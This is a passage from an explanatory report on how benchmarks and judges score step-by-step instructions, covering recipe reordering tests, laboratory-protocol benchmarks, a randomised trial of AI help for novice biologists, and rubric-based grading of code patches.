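$$1 \prec 4, \quad 2 \prec 4, \quad 3 \prec 4, \quad 4 \prec 5, \quad 5 \prec 6$$

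There are $6! = 720$ ways to arrange six steps. Only $3! = 6$ meet all five requirements, because the three preparation steps can go in any order but the other three have fixed places. All six orders produce the same fritters.

Suppose an evaluator shuffles the steps, asks a cook to put them back in order, and accepts only the order printed above. A cook who knows every dependency and picks at random among the valid orders has a one in six chance of matching it. For a procedure with $L$ valid orders, the chance is $1/L$.

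In a pure list, no step depends on any other, so all $n!$ orders are valid. The decluttering jobs that Chang and colleagues excluded from How2Everything come close to this. With six such jobs, someone choosing an order at random would match the reference one time in 720. The order they choose doesn't show whether they understand the task, and a high score would show only that they had guessed the writer's habits.

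### What StepBench tests

*StepBench* includes a reordering test of this kind. Its procedures come from 3,637 articles on the how-to website wikiHow, with each method in an article treated as a separate procedure. GPT-4.1 filtered out about a third of the procedures, then deleted unnecessary steps from the rest and reordered the remaining steps where it judged the order illogical. This left 6,885 procedures with a median of four steps.

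Experts co-wrote 96% of the source articles, but wikiHow's staff had physically tried the procedures in only 59 of the 2,920 articles. The evidence for the references therefore comes almost entirely from people reading them.

Raters accepted 81.5% of a sample of these procedures. They judged whether GPT-4.1 had kept the necessary steps, removed the unnecessary ones and produced a logical order, but not whether that order was the only logical one. If GPT-4.1 had moved the onion ahead of the courgette, raters could reasonably have approved the change, and the benchmark would then have counted only the new order as correct.

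StepBench includes five diagnostic tasks made from each procedure, and it also has models write full plans. It tests 12 models in 14 configurations, since two ran with two settings each.

| Task | What the model does | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | Chooses the final step from four options | 78.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Missing step | Chooses the step that fills a gap from four options | 78.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
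| Wrong step | Finds a step that came from another procedure | 71.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Reordering | Puts shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Next step | Writes the next step of an unfinished procedure | 79.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Full plan | Writes the whole procedure from the goal | 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The first four tasks have known answers, so a program can mark them without a judge. The researchers also know where the wrong step is because they insert it themselves, whereas How2Everything's raters often disagreed about where the fault was in a model's own procedure. But a step taken from another procedure is a different kind of fault from the wrong times and missing conditions that models produce when they write instructions.

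Scoring tasks separately can show differences between models that a single score would hide. Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid full plans at almost the same rate (67.4% and 66.2%), but Command A found the missing step in 59.1% of procedures, while Qwen3 14B found it in 24.9%, which is no better than guessing.

### StepBench's judge

A small judge called StepEval scores the next steps and full plans. The researchers trained it on about 82,000 GPT-5 verdicts, using almost the same critical-failure rule as How2Judge. To score a next step, they substitute it for the original step in the reference procedure and have StepEval judge the whole procedure. Any fault, including a conflict with a later step, should then come from the new step.

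StepEval agreed with the majority of raters on 82.5% of 200 plans. It passed 84.8% of the plans that the raters considered good and failed 80.2% of the faulty ones. These rates can't be right for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if all its plans were good, a judge with those rates would pass only 84.8% of them, and StepEval passed 92.1%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible answer:

$$\theta = \frac{0.921 + 0.802 - 1}{0.802 + 0.848 - 1} = \frac{0.723}{0.650} \approx 1.11$$

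The 92.1% is a poor estimate of how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans would work, because StepEval was probably more lenient with them than with the plans that the raters read. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans may have been clearer. The full-plan prompt sets no limit on the number of steps, so they may also have been longer, and How2Everything's judge favoured longer answers. StepEval may also favour the style of OpenAI's models because it learned from GPT-5.

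### How much of the reordering score is error

GPT-5.6 Sol's order differed from the reference in 37% of procedures. The researchers acknowledge that a different order can still be valid when some steps are interchangeable. They don't report having people check the mismatches, so the reported results don't show how many were mistakes.

The results for long procedures look worse than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference in 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. A longer procedure has more places where the order can differ. As a rough check, suppose each neighbouring pair of steps has the same 86.8% chance of coming out as in the reference, independently of the others. A nine-step procedure has eight such pairs, so the chance of a complete match is

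$$0.868^8 \approx 0.32$$

This is close to the actual figure, so the fall doesn't show that the model orders steps less reliably in longer procedures. A score that gives partial credit for nearly correct orders fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6 out of 100.

An older dataset gives some idea of how common interchangeable steps are. Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *proScript*, had crowd workers write the main events of everyday activities, such as baking a cake, and mark which had to come first. About 32% of the 3,252 activities in the training set had events that people could do in more than one order. If the same were true of StepBench's procedures, someone who knew every dependency and chose at random would match at most half of that 32%. Their score could then be no higher than

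$$0.68 + \frac{0.32}{2} = 0.84$$

Valid alternatives could therefore account for 16 or more of the 37 missing points. The true number may be lower, because models don't choose at random. They were trained on many recipes and have probably learned which ingredient writers usually prepare first.

Sakaguchi and colleagues also examined how people revised 40 model-written activities. About 16% of the revisions corrected a wrong order, while 32% changed an order that was already plausible in some contexts. For example, a traveller might get a visa before the trip or on arrival. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result suggests that people often change an order that didn't need correcting.

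StepBench's results by subject suggest the same thing. Averaged over all configurations, models matched the reference in 64% of procedures for putty, dough and slime, but only 39% of those for personal care and style. The steps for mixing slime can probably be done in fewer orders than those of a skincare routine. The researchers warn that subjects also differ in procedure length and in how well the models know them, so this is weak evidence.

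Some failures have nothing to do with order. With one setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave 440 reordering answers that the marking program couldn't parse, about 6% of the total, and each counted as wrong. With a more random setting, it gave 57 such answers.

Even so, real mistakes must explain part of the results. Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference in 16.0% of procedures, 47 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models worked on the same procedures, so valid alternative orders alone can't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol may know writers' habits better, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

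### Ranking models and judging single procedures

Models that did better at reordering also tended to write more valid plans. To measure this, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of configuration $i$, and there are $n$ configurations without ties, then

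$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Nine of the 14 configurations rank differently on the two tests, six of them by one place and three by two places, so the squared differences add up to 18:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{14 \times 195} \approx 0.96$$

The correlation stayed at 0.94 or above when the researchers kept only one configuration per model or left out GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the reordering test a quick way to get a rough ranking of models like these. Exact matching penalises valid alternatives for every model, so its scores can be too low and still rank the models well.

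The correlation doesn't show that a model writes valid plans for the same procedures that it orders correctly. Suppose a model orders 60 of 100 procedures correctly and writes valid plans for 80. It could have written valid plans for all 60 that it ordered correctly, or for only 40 of those and all 40 that it ordered incorrectly. The model's two total scores, and so the correlation across models, are the same in both cases. The researchers give a similar warning.

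Reordering also leaves out much of the work of writing a plan, because the model receives all the correct steps, including any it would have forgotten. Choosing the last step had almost the same correlation with plan validity, 0.95, so reordering's correlation may reflect models' general ability more than their skill at ordering steps.

A rank correlation also doesn't show how large a disagreement is. The original Qwen3 4B matched the reference order 38.0% of the time, and a later version matched it 35.2% of the time. But only 11.2% of the original's full plans passed, compared with 57.3% of the later version's.

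### Lower scores on newer articles

Models may have seen the wikiHow articles during training. To check for this, StepBench includes a second set of 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after the release of 11 of the 12 models. It could not be confirmed that the articles were also created after the release of the twelfth, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two sets matched by subject and number of steps, the average share of valid full plans was 16.2 points lower on the new articles. Average scores were 8.3 points lower for reordering and 7.5 points lower for next-step writing, while the other three tasks changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

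Memorisation could explain this pattern if having seen an article helps a model more with reproducing it than with choosing among given steps. But the researchers also used a slightly different process to build the new set, and its goals are shorter, averaging 7.1 words instead of 10.6. A shorter goal leaves more choices open, so a good plan is more likely to differ from the reference, and the judge may fail it for that.

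The researchers tested whether goal length explained the fall by matching the sets on it instead of on number of steps. The fall was then larger, at 19.7 points, which counts against goal length as the main cause. However, the older set had few short goals to compare with, so the test is weak. New articles may also cover products or app features that didn't exist when the models were trained, which would make the tasks harder even if no model had memorised anything.

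Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. With 214 procedures, a single model's score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The models also ranked similarly on the two sets, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 depending on the task.

### Scores that accept a valid reordering

One alternative to exact matching is a rank distance, which gives partial credit. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) uses Kendall's tau to score models that reorder shuffled recipes. Compare every pair of steps in the candidate with the same pair in the reference. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are reversed, then

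$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

For six steps there are 15 pairs. Here are four ways to order the fritter recipe:

| Order of steps | Does it work? | Exact match | Kendall's tau | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | No | 0.60 | 5 of 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 | No | No | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | Probably | No | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |

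The second order reverses the preparation steps, which is harmless but lowers tau to 0.60 because three pairs are reversed. In the third, the cook fries the mixture before making it. This recipe is useless, but it gets a higher tau than the valid one because only one pair is reversed. Rank distance measures how far an order is from the reference without accounting for whether the difference matters.

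Checking the five requirements separates the second order from the third, but not the third from the fourth, in which the cook mixes in the eggs before beating them. Those fritters would probably turn out fine, because mixing breaks up the eggs anyway. A simple count weights every dependency equally, so a judge or rater still has to decide whether a broken one is a critical failure.

Another approach is to test whether a model knows the dependencies themselves. Sakaguchi and colleagues draw each requirement as an arrow, or edge, from one step to another and compare the model's edges $\hat{E}$ with the correct ones $E$. Precision is the share of the model's edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct edges that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

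$$P = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|}, \quad R = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a model predicts that the steps of the fritter recipe can be done only in the printed order. Its five edges are $1 \prec 2$, $2 \prec 3$, $3 \prec 4$, $4 \prec 5$ and $5 \prec 6$. Three of them are in the correct set, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. Anyone who followed the model's order would still make good fritters. The low score is a fair measure of the model's knowledge of the recipe, but not of whether its instructions work.

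In *proScript*, the best model scored 75.7 out of 100 and people scored 89.3. The human score may be inflated because the researchers kept only activities on which two workers largely agreed.

*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turned the dependencies in 57 recipes into 2,840 yes-or-no questions, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" The correct answer to half of them was no. When GPT-4o gave only an answer, it was right on 92% of the questions about dependent steps but only 19% of those about independent ones. When it also gave an explanation after the answer, these figures were 86% and 57%. OpenAI's later o1-preview did better overall and had a smaller bias toward answering yes.

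The researchers also swapped independent steps in the recipes and asked the same questions again. The correct answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in only 48% of cases. It seems to have treated the printed order as a sign that one step depended on the other. A judge with this bias would tend to reject the second order in the table, even if its instructions allowed harmless reordering. The models tested are out of date, and current ones may do much better.

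*RECIPE* (2026) reports a test in which a judge's scores fell as the order of correct steps was scrambled more. The judge therefore responds to order, but the test doesn't show whether it would keep its score after a harmless change, such as swapping the courgette and the onion.

Some benchmarks score a candidate against several valid orders. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WorFBench, which covers household tasks, tool use and wikiHow articles. A program matches the model's steps to the reference steps by meaning. It then lists up to 20 valid orders and finds the longest series of matched steps that agrees with any of them. For the fritters, the second order in the table would get full marks and the third would get 83%.

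A limit of 20 orders is enough for the fritters but not for every recipe. *TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) gives a mayonnaise recipe in which four of the nine steps can go in any order. Those four steps alone allow 24 orders, so a procedure could lose marks for using a valid order that isn't on the list. Geiger and colleagues' shirts and tops had thousands of valid orders.

WorFBench computes a second score from the largest part of the model's dependency graph that matches the reference graph, so it doesn't need to list the possible orders. GPT-4 scored 67.3 for its sequences and 52.5 for its graphs. When Qiao and colleagues supplied the correct steps and asked only for the dependencies, its graph score rose to 74.6. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from how GPT-4 had worded or divided the steps, not from mistakes about their order.

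### Marking the dependencies

All these methods except exact matching and rank distance need someone to mark the dependencies first. In *MATEO* (2026), annotators draw connections between steps and leave steps unconnected if they can go in any order. A missing connection can therefore mean either that two steps are independent or that the annotator overlooked a dependency.

Marking which steps depend on others takes a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues collected 11,105 dependencies for 1,612 tasks and trained their annotators over three rounds. Early mistakes included marking only some of the dependencies and writing a single sequence instead of a graph. The paper gives the average time per task as 1,138 minutes, probably a misprint for 1,138 seconds (about 19 minutes). At that rate, StepBench's 6,885 procedures would take about 2,200 hours, though they are shorter and might go faster.

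Language models could do the work more cheaply, and some researchers already use them. In *RegulAR* (2026), which describes an assistant that guides people through tasks, a language model builds the graph from written instructions. *RegulAR* treats actions within one step as possible in any order unless the instructions give one. But the model may introduce the same mistakes that the graph should help to detect. In *TaskLAMA*, a model with a few examples in its prompt judged 47.5% of step pairs correctly, while always answering "no dependency" would have scored 53.8%. Training on the annotators' work raised the model's accuracy to 78.6%.

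Automatic checks catch only some of these mistakes. GPT-4 generated WorFBench's reference graphs, and Qiao and colleagues discarded about 30% of the data because the graphs didn't agree with the original sequence of steps. Their check detects dependencies that point backwards, such as frying before mixing, but not unnecessary ones that point forwards. If GPT-4 had added a requirement to grate the courgette before chopping the onion, the graph would have passed. Five volunteers therefore reviewed the test set by hand.

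StepBench could estimate how much its reordering score understates models' ability by graphing the dependencies in only a sample of its procedures. At 19 minutes each, people could mark the dependencies in a random sample of 200 procedures in about 63 hours. A program could then count how many of each model's mismatched orders violate a dependency.

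## Laboratory protocols: written steps and hands-on results

A laboratory protocol is a procedure for an experiment, written so that another scientist can repeat it. Small details matter more than in most recipes, and following a protocol often takes practised manual skill. Researchers have given language models written tests on protocols and have also watched people use models in real laboratories. Models often do well on the written tests, but in the largest laboratory trial of its kind, novices with access to models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet.

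### A fixed set of actions for each protocol

O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, developed an early way to score protocols without a laboratory. Its results are now history, but the method shows what a program can compare. They used 100 published biology protocols and processed each one in four stages:

1. GPT-4 read the protocol and wrote a set of named actions, about ten on average, that were enough to carry it out.
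2. It rewrote the protocol as a sequence of these actions, with details such as amounts attached to each.
3. A laboratory scientist checked the result line by line and corrected it. In 59 of the 100 protocols, nothing needed changing.
4. The model under test received the title, a short description and the set of actions, and had to write the sequence.

This resembles translating household plans into VirtualHome's allowed actions, but here the actions come from the answer itself, so they give the model a hint. Their order was also a hint, since GPT-4's accuracy at choosing the next action fell from 71% to 57% when the researchers shuffled the list.

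To score a whole sequence, a program counts how many actions it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's sequence into the reference:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{replacements}}{\text{number of actions in the reference}}$$

Like Kendall's tau, this score can rank a useless procedure above a good one. In the tea procedure, putting the leaves in the pot before boiling the kettle takes two edits to undo, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Leaving out the tea leaves takes only one edit to undo, so the distance is 0.2.

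With a shuffled list, about 93% of the actions GPT-4 used were in the reference, and it included about 88% of the reference actions, but its average distance from the reference was 0.72. Some of that distance could come from valid alternative orders. The program scored amounts and other details separately, partly with BLEU.

GPT-4 also judged whether the reference protocol or a model's version better matched the description. It chose the model's version in 36% to 44% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Either many of the models' protocols were good or GPT-4 couldn't recognise the bad ones, and the test can't show which.

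GPT-4 wrote two new protocols using actions from existing ones. A scientist judged both accurate, and the researchers carried out one of them successfully. This shows that a model-written protocol could work when skilled people follow it, but one success is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

### Questions, errors and real revisions

Other benchmarks test models with questions about protocols. *K-Bench* (2026) lists protocol comprehension among the skills covered by LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024. LAB-Bench's protocol questions are multiple-choice. A typical one describes a protocol with a planted mistake and a disappointing result, and the model must choose the change that would fix the problem.

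A second version of the benchmark is still difficult for models. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that, with access to tools, Gemini 3 Pro answered 62% of the protocol questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 59%. The study's system scored 63%. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6.

BioProBench combines questions about protocols with tasks such as finding errors and putting steps in order. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 71% of the questions correctly and scored 68% on the error task. On the ordering task, it reproduced the exact order 49% of the time, with a Kendall's tau of 0.73. As with *StepBench*, some of the mismatched orders may be valid. The study's own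 model scored higher, but its training data partly overlaps with BioProBench, so the researchers advise treating the results as a rough guide.

Both benchmarks use laboratory problems that somebody has already turned into questions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) starts instead from changes that scientists made to published protocols for their own work. Its 149 tasks ask a model to make a similar change, and a weighted rubric checks whether the answer deals with the consequences for later steps. *K-Bench* points out that this approach brings the test closer to real work but leaves it without a clean answer key. A scientist's change is evidence only of what that scientist thought was necessary, unless a record shows that the new version worked.

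The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores whole protocols. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a 10-point feasibility rubric that two language models apply. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. By this measure, models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible.

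AISI also had people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using AI models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% in the AI group. This is a large benefit, but it applies to writing a protocol, not to carrying one out.

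### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models help people do laboratory work. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

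Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and had them identify the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

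The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first ratio has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

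Several secondary results favour the group with AI models. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted every participant. On average, its members succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A statistical model fitted to all the tasks after the trial estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

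Together these results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but each is weak evidence. The difference among regular attenders had a P value of 0.025, but this came from a one-sided test for a benefit and wasn't corrected for testing several tasks. A two-sided test would give a value close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Leaving out people who stopped attending could also have made the groups less comparable. The results for the 22 steps aren't independent, because someone who gets further in a task completes more of them.

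### Too few successes to compare

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. Because only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, the trial couldn't reliably detect even a large benefit.

If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Even if the odds had tripled, the trial would have missed the difference about a quarter of the time.

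An earlier pilot had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a three-day experiment, five using OpenAI's o1 model and five using only the internet. Three people in the o1 group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do alone.

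### Clumsy hands or wrong advice

One explanation for the larger trial's low completion rate is that text can't teach manual skill. Early results for measuring liquids were so poor that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day to let participants move on. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

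However, the results don't fit this explanation completely. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, although part of that task requires no manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looked more closely at the part in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

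Their laboratory notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

The 41% may be too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, many attempts could not have succeeded however skilfully people carried them out. In the recorded conversations, models often gave wrong advice about this choice. An expert with the DNA sequences could have found the mistake by reading, so a good text evaluation could have caught the cause of some of the laboratory failures.

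Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is good evidence that the written advice has improved, and the 2025 completion rates are a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. But the comparison covers only the written advice, so it doesn't show how much more often people would succeed in the laboratory.

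### What the written steps leave out

Following even correct advice takes work that a text score doesn't measure. A common fault in BioPlanner's converted protocols was a number without a unit. O'Donoghue and colleagues thought a competent scientist could usually cope with this, but a novice might not. *How2Everything*'s judge can fail a procedure for such an omission, regardless of who will follow it.

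Equipment also varies. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A judge who had only the text would have no reason to object, since many machines have a red button. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

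People also have to notice when a step has gone wrong. Written troubleshooting questions don't test this, because they already describe the problem. AISI reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on such questions, and that by mid-2025 models had also overtaken experts on questions with photographs. In the trial, however, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, so the model had no image from which to recognise a failed step.

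Benchmark builders are starting to test more of this work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw results. It uses raw results because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of ordinary experiments. These tasks are closer to laboratory conditions, but somebody still has to produce the results and decide to show them to the agent.

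### A person using a model is not a procedure

Participants in both trials asked their own questions, so neither trial tested a fixed set of instructions. In the larger trial, participants could also combine answers from several models with videos and websites, and new models became available during the final weeks. When someone failed, the cause could have been a wrong answer, a badly worded question, a correct answer that the person ignored or a handling error.

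The results therefore can't give a false-pass rate for any judge of written protocols. To measure one, researchers would have to score a set of protocols and then have people carry them out exactly as written. As with software instructions, the trial would need a control, in this case protocols that experts had already tested. Experienced scientists should also try the protocols, though they might repair faults without mentioning it.

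How much people used the models also doesn't establish whether the models helped, since people may ask more questions either because they have got further or because they are stuck. AISI reports, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. In the larger trial, heavier use didn't clearly predict success at growing cells.

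### Safety assessments that rely on written answers

Governments and AI companies want to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm with biology. They can't responsibly have people attempt the real task, so they rely on written tests and on trials with harmless substitutes.

When a judge grades everyday instructions, a false pass is usually worse than a false fail, because someone follows a faulty procedure. In a safety assessment, a false fail can be worse, because rejecting a dangerous procedure that would have worked makes the model look safer than it is. A strict judge that suits a how-to benchmark may therefore be the wrong choice for a safety assessment.

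AISI's laboratory checks are a sensible way to test a rubric, but their value depends on which protocols AISI tried. Trying only high-scoring protocols can reveal false passes, which score well but fail in the lab. To find false fails, which score badly but work, evaluators would also have to try some low-scoring protocols, using safe experiments. AISI doesn't publish how many protocols it tried or how it chose them, so outsiders can't estimate how often either error occurs.

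High written scores can also overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Before the larger trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by one of the trial's organisers, published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Yet in the trial, few novices with access to o3 and similar models completed the core tasks. This does not prove that the models are safe, because the trial had little statistical power and tested beginners rather than trained scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against using its results to estimate the worst case.

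The results of a laboratory trial can also be out of date by the time they appear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a summary of the same essay, recommends running trials about every six months to check what written benchmarks suggest. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This makes sense when written scores are already high, because an inconclusive trial gives little reason to wait.

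## Code patches: comparing judges with test results

Carrying out thousands of laboratory protocols to check a judge's scores would take years. Checking a judge's scores on computer code is much faster. The judge reads a proposed change to a program and scores it, then a computer runs the changed program through a set of tests. Researchers can compare the scores with the test results to measure what the judge missed by only reading the code.

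A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project, together with their earlier versions. A patch is a list of lines to remove from those files and lines to add. This one changes a default setting in Django, a toolkit for building websites:

```
- FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = None
+ FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = 0o644
```

The value `0o644` lets the owner of an uploaded file edit it and everyone else only read it.

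The task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports, called issues, from the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent receives an issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and edits the files until it decides to stop. The evaluator adds the grading tests only after that, so the agent never sees them (Yang, Yu and Desell, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, 2026). Under the usual rule, a patch resolves the issue if every test that should start passing does so and every test that passed before still passes (Kim, Wang and colleagues, *Coherence Collapse*, 2026). Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks from 12 projects.

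### Criteria drawn from the repository

A judge that sees only the issue and the patch can't tell how the rest of the program uses the changed lines. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) address this in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* by having an agent first study the repository and write a rubric for the task. A judge then uses the rubric to score any number of patches.

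The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in a copy of the repository without its version history, so it can't look up the real fix there. It writes yes-or-no criteria about which files the patch edits, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it damages anything else and how the changed code should behave. Any correct patch should be able to meet every criterion. The agent learns only one thing about the reference patch, its number of changed lines $L$, which sets a target for the number of criteria:

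$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

The median reference patch changes seven lines, which gives a target of nine criteria.

The judge, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, reads the issue, the patch and the criteria but can't open the repository. It marks each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not met ($s_i = 0$). Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, which the judge doesn't see, and the patch's score is

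$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A simplified rubric for the Django task might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| New uploads get the permission `0o644` by default | 3 | Yes |
| A website's own setting still overrides the default | 3 | Yes |
| A website can still switch the feature off | 2 | No |
| The patch makes no unrelated changes | 1 | Yes |

This patch scores 7/9, or about 0.78. The score is an estimate of how much of the task the patch gets right, weighted by importance. It isn't a 78% chance of passing the tests, because a patch can fail them by missing a single requirement.

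Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that 15 coding systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the patches had passed the tests. Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and judging a patch costs about half a cent.

### How much the scores vary

The judge was fairly consistent when it used the same rubric. Gerek and colleagues had it score 400 patches five times each, and 275 of them got the same score every time. Scores for the same patch had an average standard deviation of 0.02. Switching on moderate reasoning made the scores less consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. It also changed the average scores of 107 patches by more than 0.10 each, though we can't tell from the experiment which setting was more accurate.

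A new rubric made much more difference. When the agent wrote three separate rubrics for each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation rose to 0.08. Two equally good patches can therefore score several points out of 100 apart if they are graded with different rubrics.

Good average consistency can also hide large individual errors. On the Django task, four systems made the same single effective change, but three of their patches scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

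### Separating good patches from bad ones

The human-written reference patches, which pass the tests, scored 0.81 on average. Only 12% met every criterion, and 9% scored below 0.5. The patches lost the most points on criteria about which files to edit. A low score could mean that the rubric demanded something unnecessary, that the judge misread the patch, or that the patch had a real weakness, and the scores alone can't show which.

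Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.836, and those that failed averaged 0.513. The researchers didn't set a pass mark, but if an evaluator accepted every patch scoring at least 0.836, about 18% of the failing patches would get through. The same mark would reject between a quarter and a half of the reference patches, since their lower quartile is 0.739 and their median is 0.880.

The scores work better for comparing patches for the same task. The measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take every pair made up of one passing and one failing patch, and count how often the passing patch scores higher:

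$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a judge scores two passing patches 0.9 and 0.6, and two failing patches 0.7 and 0.3. The passing patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one passing and one failing patch, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

Across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, the average was 0.826. The judge ordered every pair correctly on 27% of these tasks and did no better than guessing on 9%. Gerek and colleagues had used test results from 85 tasks to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, but the average was slightly higher (0.838) on tasks they hadn't used, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

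Memorisation might explain part of this result. The model that wrote the rubrics was trained after the benchmark's fixes were public, so they may have been in its training data. The judge was less reliable on passing patches written differently from the reference (AUROC 0.763) than on those that resembled it (0.872), but it could still recognise many of them.

Some of its mistakes were basic. One patch for Astropy, an astronomy toolkit, made the requested change but also inserted a line with invalid syntax elsewhere in the file. The program couldn't load, yet the patch scored 0.943. A simple syntax checker could have found the error without running the code.

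### Failing patches from better systems

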